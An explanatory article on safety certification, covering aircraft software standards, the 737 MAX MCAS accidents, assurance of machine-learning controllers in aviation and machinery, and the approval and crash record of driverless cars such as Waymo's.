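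For machinery, ISO 13849-1 (2023 edition) also uses three two-option ratings: whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. These determine a performance level from a to e. When workers often reach into a press that can crush a hand, the level is e if they could not pull back in time and d if they could. Level e allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 3.

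### Why software needs different evidence

Relays and sensors wear out or break at random, and suppliers can count how often. A mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day, including the copy in a backup computer, and it causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Testing cannot show that such failures are as rare as they must be on an airliner.

The FAA therefore uses its hourly figures only for causes that engineers can treat statistically. For mistakes in requirements, design and code, it relies on development assurance, which is a set of planned checks during development to find and correct them. The worse the possible effect of a mistake, the more checks the developers must do.

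The accepted guide for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect an error in it could have.

| Worst effect | Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on every decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
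| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |

Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. This is much harder for a neural network, because individual weights don't correspond to individual requirements.

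The last column of the table describes structural coverage. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Any gap means a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

Suppose a program pushes an aircraft's nose down only if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the nose is too high. Level B requires testing both outcomes of this decision, which can be done with two tests. Level A requires at least four: one in which all three conditions hold, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten such conditions, Level A would take 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

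DO-178C also requires independence, which means someone other than the author checks the work. This applies to 30 objectives at Level A but only five at Level C.

### One function from hazard to evidence

A hypothetical function can push an airliner's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail. Doing so at the wrong moment could put the aircraft into a dive, so engineers class this failure condition as catastrophic. It must occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

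The engineers use two computers, each with its own sensor. The first moves the stabiliser. The second calculates the same command and switches the function off if the two disagree. Suppose the first computer or its sensor produces a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours. The second fails once in a million hours, and nobody notices when it does. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed is never more than one in 10,000. The rate of undetected dangerous commands is then at most

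$$10^{-5}\times\left(10^{-6}\times 100\right)=10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Without those tests, the chance that the second computer had failed would reach about 6% by the end of a 60,000-hour life, and the rate would be nearly 600 times the limit.

Besides this calculation, the FAA expects the manufacturer to show that adding a means of detecting the hidden failure would be impractical. Other analyses must show that no shared power supply, wiring or maintenance mistake could disable both computers. The 100-hour test becomes a mandatory part of the maintenance schedule. The software must meet Level A, although EASA lets manufacturers take some account of independence between parts of a design when they assign levels.

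If the engineers had classed the same failure condition as major, the limit would be 10,000 times looser. The first computer and its sensor could then meet that limit on their own, with software at Level C.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function much like this one, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle was above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

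In October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59° higher than the aircraft's other sensor. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the crash killed 157 people.

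Boeing classed unintended MCAS movement as major in normal flight because it reasoned that pilots could hold the nose up with the control column alone, and assumed that they would respond correctly within three seconds. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigation agency, traced the consequences of this classification in its final report on the Lion Air crash. Because the class was only major, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor input or analyze the effects of each component's failure, which could have revealed the dependence on one sensor. In a separate analysis, Boeing calculated that losing one angle sensor and getting a false reading from the other was extremely improbable, but the false reading alone was enough to activate MCAS.

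The assumption about pilots came from FAA guidance, and Boeing tested it in a simulator. According to the NTSB, the tests moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and triggered alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, eventually switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. KNKT also found that pilots should have been told about MCAS.

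The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reassessed MCAS after making it more powerful. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing failed to repeat its safety assessments. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator in 2016 and did not change their classification. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included movement to MCAS's full limit, but KNKT found that none had reached the final limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing raised the limit during development, so the two statements may refer to different stages. KNKT also found that Boeing had not documented the updated analysis,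 so the FAA's specialists may not have known about the change.

In its account of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS activation as the second.

### Did the method fail, or its inputs?

There is a good case for blaming the information used in the safety assessment. If Boeing had classed the failure condition as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the one-sensor design. KNKT also concluded that a more severe classification should have led Boeing to avoid that design. The rules cannot work properly if a manufacturer gets the severity wrong or withholds a test result that contradicts its assumptions.

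But the method made this mistake easy to make and hard to find. The class determined how much analysis Boeing had to do, and a fuller analysis might have shown that the class was wrong. The assumption that pilots would respond correctly reduced the requirements, yet nobody had to estimate the probability that they would. Boeing in effect used a failure rate of zero for pilots, while engineers have to justify a failure rate of one in 100,000 for hardware.

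*U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* (AirlineGeeks) quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complaining that Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification in order: "it was compliant and people died". The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It directed both recommendations at the certification method because the same process was still in use for other aircraft.

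The FAA's 2024 circular partly addresses this. It implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not substitute crew action for sound design. However, the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, and a manufacturer may assume a correct response if the crew can recognise the failure and the workload is not excessive.

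Even a correct calculation of the hardware failure rate might have missed the cause of the Lion Air crash. KNKT found that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the faulty sensor, and that mechanics then fitted it to the aircraft with an error of about 21°. A failure rate based on sensors wearing out would not have included this kind of mistake.

### What process evidence can show

A complete set of Level A evidence shows that developers traced the requirements, ran the tests and had other people check the work. But no formula converts the 71 completed objectives into a failure rate, and two programs with identical paperwork can contain different numbers of mistakes. Critics object to treating Level A software as if it met the one-in-a-billion limit, because nobody has shown that it does.

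The checks also depend on having the right requirements. In the earlier example with three conditions, all four tests would pass even if the angle sensor was off by 20°. Investigators traced the MCAS activations to false sensor readings, and the software responded to them as designed. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way.

Certification sometimes misses a plain discrepancy. Boeing's description of the 737 MAX included an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the alert did not work as intended. KNKT found that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the aircraft entered service. Without the alert, the fault was harder for both pilots and mechanics to diagnose.

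Defenders of the system can cite its service history, as the FAA does when it explains why the limits have not changed since Concorde. That history is evidence about the combined effect of design rules, software checks, maintenance and trained pilots, but it cannot show how much the software checks contributed. It is also weaker evidence for new kinds of design. When a manufacturer relies on an older system's record, the FAA asks it to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies.

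Layered protection is another defence. If two layers fail independently, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testers could support the 32,000-hour figure for each layer with about 95,000 hours of failure-free operation, or 40 days with 100 test units. But layers, like programs written by separate teams, may not fail independently. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the second layer, and the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that made it harder for them to respond.

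## Certifying controllers that contain machine learning

Conventional software checks rely on a written description of what the program should do, and on a reviewer being able to find the lines of code that do it. In machine learning, developers supply examples instead, and an optimisation program adjusts thousands or millions of weights until the outputs fit those examples. Regulators and industry committees are still working out what evidence should replace the old checks, and some of the most detailed proposals come from aviation.

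### Why tracing and coverage stop working

Suppose a landing controller steers an aircraft using a neural network that locates the runway in camera images. One requirement is that the network find the runway when snow covers its edges. If this were ordinary software, an auditor could ask which lines of code deal with snow. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so retraining it on snowy runways can change its answers for dry ones.

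Tracing from code back to requirements also fails. A network may have learned to find the runway partly from the car park beside it, because both appeared in most of the training images, and no line of code would reveal this.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, fails more completely. The code that runs a network consists mainly of short loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function such as ReLU, and processing one image uses every weight. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would leave the coverage at 100%. Coverage can reveal an untested line in the loops, but not what the network has learned.

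### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, in which developers take planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting component performs as required, including on new data. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W, which adds data management, training and checks on both. EASA set out objectives for this process in a 2024 concept paper. The example below shows how the steps might apply to the landing controller, using invented figures.

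The developer first defines the operating domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least 5 km. The learned component also needs a more detailed description, covering the sun's angle, the runway's size in pixels and dirt on the lens. EASA calls this second description the component's operational design domain, a term carmakers use for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle. EASA sets the objective but prescribes no method, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) develops one and tries it on a collision-avoidance system.

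The description of the operating conditions determines what data the developer has to collect. If it has five conditions with four ranges each, there are 1,024 combinations, and collecting 100 images of each would require 102,400 images. Even a million images might not include a snowy runway under a low sun. The developer also has to check the labels and keep the training and test data independent. If images from one flight appear in both sets, the network can score well on the test by recognising the flight.

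During training, the developer records how each version of the network was produced, from the raw data to the final weights, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its source. If the developer wants to argue that the training process reliably produces safe networks, the training tools need approval too. EASA prefers that the developer base the argument on the finished network, which no longer changes.

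Accuracy is measured at the next step, when the developer chooses performance measures and tests the network on independent data that reflect real operation. For example, the network might be required to place the runway's centreline within 2 m of its true position in 99.9% of images. But a figure like this counts all errors equally, while some errors matter more than others in the safety assessment.

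Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a neural network that identifies which electrical device someone has connected to an aircraft's computer, so that the computer can control it. They used coloured LEDs as test devices. Confusing two colours has no effect on safety. Mistaking a broken LED for a working one is a major failure, because the light stays dark while the system registers it as on. Mistaking some other device for an LED could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. Each of these mistakes counts as one wrong answer in an accuracy score, so the developer needs a separate error rate for each kind of failure.

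EASA also asks for a numerical limit on the error rate for new data. Robustness tests check how the system responds to inputs that are slightly wrong or completely unfamiliar. For example, a little blur in the image should move the landing controller's estimate of the centreline by no more than, say, half a metre, and when shown a picture of a motorway, the controller should report that no runway is in view.

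During integration, developers move the network from the training computers to a smaller computer on the aircraft. They often store each weight with fewer digits to save space, which changes some of the network's outputs, so they have to show that the conversion has not degraded the network. If they later change the aircraft's computer, they have to work out which evidence is still valid. The ordinary software standard still applies to the code that runs the network.

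Operators continue monitoring the system in service, recording data and watching for falling performance or for conditions that drift from those in training. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposal does not permit learning during operation. Developers retrain offline and introduce each new version through a documented change.

The FAA has given industry a similar list. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for how well the network fits its data, its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes, the completeness of the data, and the network's behaviour inside and outside the operating domain. A benchmark score covers only the fit to the data and part of the expected error on new inputs.

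### A generalisation bound worked through

A generalisation bound is a provable limit on a model's error rate for new data. Suppose a model gives wrong answers with probability $p$. The chance that it nevertheless gets $n$ independent examples right is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Training complicates this, because it picks the model after looking at the examples. If it picks from $M$ possible models, the chance that any model with an error rate of $p$ or more fits all the examples by luck is at most $Me^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives a bound with 95% confidence:

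$$p\ \le\ \frac{\ln M+3}{n}$$

If a tiny model has ten weights, each with 256 possible values, $M$ is $256^{10}$ and $\ln M$ is about 55. If the model gets 100,000 recorded landing approaches right, its error rate is below 0.058%, or about one in 1,700. An ACAS Xu network, the collision-avoidance example from earlier, has about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, $\ln M$ is about 288,000, and the same record gives a bound of 288%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Sharper bounds exist, but they need further assumptions or measurements.

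A fresh test set avoids the problem because the developer finalizes the model before testing it. $M$ is then 1, and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound of $3/n$, however large the network. After 100,000 new approaches without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 100,000. If the developer tries 20 versions on the same test set and keeps one that made no errors, $M$ is 20 and the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

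Aviation limits are much stricter. A wrong runway position matters only during landing, so the limit applies to each flight. The table shows how many error-free approaches are needed, assuming every wrong position causes the failure.

| Limit per flight | Any fixed network, on new test data | Ten-weight model, on its training data | ACAS Xu-sized network, on its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5.8 million | 29 billion |
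| Hazardous, 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 580 million | 2.9 trillion |
| Catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 58 billion | 290 trillion |

A developer with a good simulator could run 300,000 approaches. A simulator that generates realistic images can't feasibly run three billion, and simulated approaches support a claim about real ones only if the simulator is accurate.

The formula also requires the examples to come from the same distribution as real landings. In a closed loop, the network's errors affect its later inputs, so the developer has to count whole approaches that the network helped to fly, not images from approaches that human pilots flew.

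It is not settled whether these limits should apply to a network's errors. Regulators apply them to random hardware failures but not to mistakes in software. A network's errors fit neither group well, because the network always gives the same answer to the same image but still has a measurable error rate. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard, describes a deployed model on one slide as software that is either correct or incorrect, and safety on the same slide as a matter of performance at accepted error thresholds. These views are compatible if the requirement itself includes a permitted error rate, but then somebody has to derive that rate from the hazards.

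### Law, proposals and standards

The documents that deal with learned components differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | High-risk AI in many sectors |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applying from January 2027 | Machines, including safety functions that use machine learning |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Aviation AI that assists people or cooperates with them |
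| EASA's concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Strategy | Aviation AI, starting with less critical uses |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft voluntary standard | Supervised learning in aviation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Voluntary specification | AI in safety functions across industries |

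EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal would turn much of learning assurance into formal specifications and add requirements for human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet replied to them.

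The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to parts of this approach. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose workings nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Read strictly, the second condition would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to each audience. A pilot needs to know when to distrust an output, while an investigator needs far more detail.

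EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a human may supervise from a distance or not at all. Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because it has no fixed set of correct answers to inspect. The controller generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so an assessor has to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of situations the controller explored.

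According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA would also depart from traditional certification by allowing a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to meet an assurance level one step lower than usual. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that people also die when a useful warning system is delayed. But a developer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much service history, and the average benefit may not show that the system causes a new kind of accident.

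The FAA has written no comparable set of rules. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, uses existing procedures wherever possible and starts with less critical functions. It separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before approval, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting, and covers learned systems first. In an early case, Collins Aerospace proposed replacing a slower conventional algorithm with a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The software is only Level D because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document.

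ARP6983 and ED-324 are the US and European names of one standard, which engineers from industry, universities and regulators are writing. The first edition covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and are used in software up to Level C, where the worst effect is a major failure. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

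No law requires manufacturers to use DO-178C, but it has become the usual way to comply with FAA and EASA rules because both regulators accept it. ED-324 needs the same acceptance. The FAA's main concern is that the draft focuses on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished network. EASA has worried that the standard might arrive too late for its own rulemaking.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing car safety standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, data quality, protective design, testing and the argument that connects the evidence. ISO/IEC TS 22440 has a wider scope and connects AI with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report that sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods,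 and those for which no adequate methods are known. Neither specification gives a developer legal approval.

### The AI Act and machinery

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lives. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developers must guard against biased outputs feeding back into its training. Security measures must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

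The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The maker of an automated insulin pump could state that patients' glucose stayed in range 76% of the time, but Article 15 does not settle whether 76% is enough. Evidence on how often glucose fell dangerously low has to come through the maker's risk management and medical device law. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) argues that useful general criteria are hard to write because high-risk systems vary so much. It proposes a common principle for choosing the level of accuracy, with more detailed guidance for each field. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) finds a persistent gap between the Act's duties and the technical means of verifying that they are met.

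The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in water and electricity networks. The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

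Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's attempt to do this.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk duties to machinery directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Negotiators of the 2026 amendment agreed to treat machinery more like aviation, with AI requirements set through machinery law. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A robot's learned system for detecting people would be an obvious candidate for this assessment, but it is unclear whether "self-evolving behaviour" includes a network that stops learning before sale.

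### Confinement or direct assurance

Many engineers would accept an imperfect network if a conventional, verified monitor could overrule it. For the landing controller, 100,000 approaches without a wrong runway position put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 in 100,000. If an independent monitor misses no more than one wrong position in 30,000, the two together meet the limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures. Engineers can support a figure like one in 30,000 with established methods, without proving anything about the network's weights.

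Such a monitor is hard to find for landing. Suppose satellite navigation can check the runway's position to within 30 m. A sideways error of 25 m would pass the check and put the aircraft off the side of a runway 45 m wide. A monitor precise enough to catch that error could steer the aircraft itself, so the network would be unnecessary.

This objection is weaker for collision avoidance, where the network only compresses an existing table of advice. For that use, Werner and colleagues favour a "safety net", the store of corrections described earlier.

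A monitor may also need machine learning. In the system that identifies electrical devices, Luettig and colleagues used a second neural network to reject devices unlike any in the training data. This network protects against the fire hazard, so it needs its own direct assurance.

Supporters of direct assurance want evidence about the learned part itself. One way to present that evidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety cases to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. A safety case makes assumptions explicit so that critics can challenge each one, but its evidence must still come from testing and verification.

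A working group with members from NASA and the FAA has proposed three "overarching properties" that a direct argument should establish. The specified behaviour must match what people want, the system must behave as specified in foreseeable conditions, and any part of the system that nobody required must not cause unacceptable harm. The third is the hardest to show for a neural network, as the landing network that relied on a car park illustrates. Verification tools are of little help here because nobody can define every possible image of a runway, which is the same problem they have with pedestrians.

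Current aviation policy gives neither side a route to the most critical functions. EASA will not at first accept learned components that contain Level A or B software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not allow a lower level just because the component is part of a larger system. The FAA did not allow Collins a lower level on those grounds either. These limits are cautious where there is a simple, independent check and a safe fallback, such as abandoning a landing and climbing away. They are easier to defend where there is no independent check. In that case, 300,000 tests without a failure can support the limit for major failures, but they fall short of the limit for catastrophic failures by a factor of 10,000.

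## Approving and monitoring driverless cars

Driverless taxis already rely on neural networks to detect pedestrians, a task that nobody can specify completely. New international rules require developers of driverless cars to present a safety case before release and to report what happens on the road afterwards. Vehicle regulators have not picked a single score that a car must reach.

### One branch of a safety case

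A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly, and gives arguments for why the evidence is enough. The evidence has to meet acceptance criteria that the developer sets in advance.

One of the narrower claims might be that the car stops for school buses. US states generally require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo assesses whether its cars obey traffic rules. Engineers interpret each rule, test the car in scenarios, and compare its predicted behaviour on the road with a target. The following example uses invented figures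 to show how this might work for school buses.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements match the law | Legal review for each state served | No unresolved question |
| The car meets the requirements in foreseeable situations | Simulated encounters at night, in rain and at junctions | A minimum score in every group of scenarios |
| The car almost always stops in real traffic | Logs of real encounters | Violations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence |

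By the zero-failure bound, the last criterion needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

A reviewer then looks for facts that would defeat the argument. The simulated buses might always stand in the car's own lane, while real ones also stop across a junction. A test driver might have braked before the car could break the rule, so the log records a success. A good safety case addresses each of these doubts, but only if somebody has raised it.

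Two standards help developers find hazards they have missed. ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed and are still dangerous, for example because low sun blinds a camera. Under ISO 21448, developers reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. The standard also distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the criterion is met. In the school-bus branch, the validation target is the 3,000 encounters.

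UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case. Philip Koopman, whose work with Widen on redefining safety is discussed above, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the developer must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers must also choose indicators to track after release, such as the number of violations per 1,000 school-bus encounters, that would show if a claim in the safety case had stopped being true.

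### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Their technical content is largely the same, but their legal effects differ (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and the participating countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

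Regulation No. 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. The United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, countries are expected to start incorporating at least part of the template or explain in writing why they cannot.

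Both sets of rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. They leave out ordinary cruise control. A manufacturer has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system covering the whole life of the product, from design to retirement, and auditors check it.
- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test environments, including the simulators, are credible.
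- It must submit a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews.
- It must monitor its vehicles in service, report significant safety events, and fit a device that records safety-relevant data.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. One argument for this approach is that developers can tune a car to a published test, as they can to a benchmark. An airport shuttle and a city taxi also face different dangers, so a single set of tests would suit neither. The industry also doesn't agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to show that a car is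 ready.

Approval depends on an assessor's judgement, which is a drawback because two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, the more lenient authority's approval would carry weight in other countries. China has said its national rules will build on the draft with more detailed provisions.

### The competent and careful driver

The rules do set one general standard, which is that an automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, set out the behaviour that careful driving requires, or combine approaches.

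Comparing an automated car with a reference driver sets a different pass mark for each situation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car doing 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 m away, the automated car must also avoid the collision. If the pedestrian is 25 m away, the reference driver would hit them at about 22 km/h, so a collision at that speed would not by itself show that the automated car is worse.

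Comparing a driverless car with the average human driver in crash statistics is a weaker test than comparing it with an unimpaired driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If impaired drivers covered 5% of all miles and had 40% of the serious crashes (invented figures), everyone else would have 60% of the crashes in 95% of the miles, a rate 37% below the average. A car that beat the average by 30% would still have a higher rate of serious crashes than unimpaired drivers.

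In simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its driverless cars with a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It compares their crash rate with that of the whole driving population, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive.

### Waymo's release criteria

Before releasing new software, Waymo reviews it against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues, who work for the company, set out in full.

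| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, poor specifications and misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
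| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scenario scores and rates of violation |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
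| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | New problems in the fleet, with the power to suspend service |

The listed criteria cover much that a benchmark score leaves out. "Impeded progress", for example, deals with taxis that stop safely but block other traffic. Some criteria still average over different outcomes. In collision avoidance testing, reviewers grade groups of scenarios, so doing better than the reference driver in one scenario can offset doing worse in another.

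A senior committee reviews the reports on all twelve and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board can also limit how the company uses the software, by prohibiting driving in dense fog, updating a few cars first, or capping the fleet's mileage. If engineers can rule out only rates above one serious crash per 5 million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.1.

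Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review starts, but none has formal priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues say the final step combines the evidence qualitatively, because nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number. They also say that single events have blocked or restricted past deployments.

The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell from it how hard the criteria are to meet. The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but both groups work for Waymo. An assessor under the UN rules would be better placed to challenge the targets.

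### The record on the road

Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

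| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

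The benchmark comes from police records for the same areas. Waymo's researchers excluded freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. They also raised the injury crash rate for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They did not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

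The researchers also could not adjust for differences in the time of day, and none of these cities has much snow. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stranded taxi and hits a tree, the crash is not counted, although police records have the same gap for human-driven cars.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases in which a human was driving, they had 736 crashes involving several companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes,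 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

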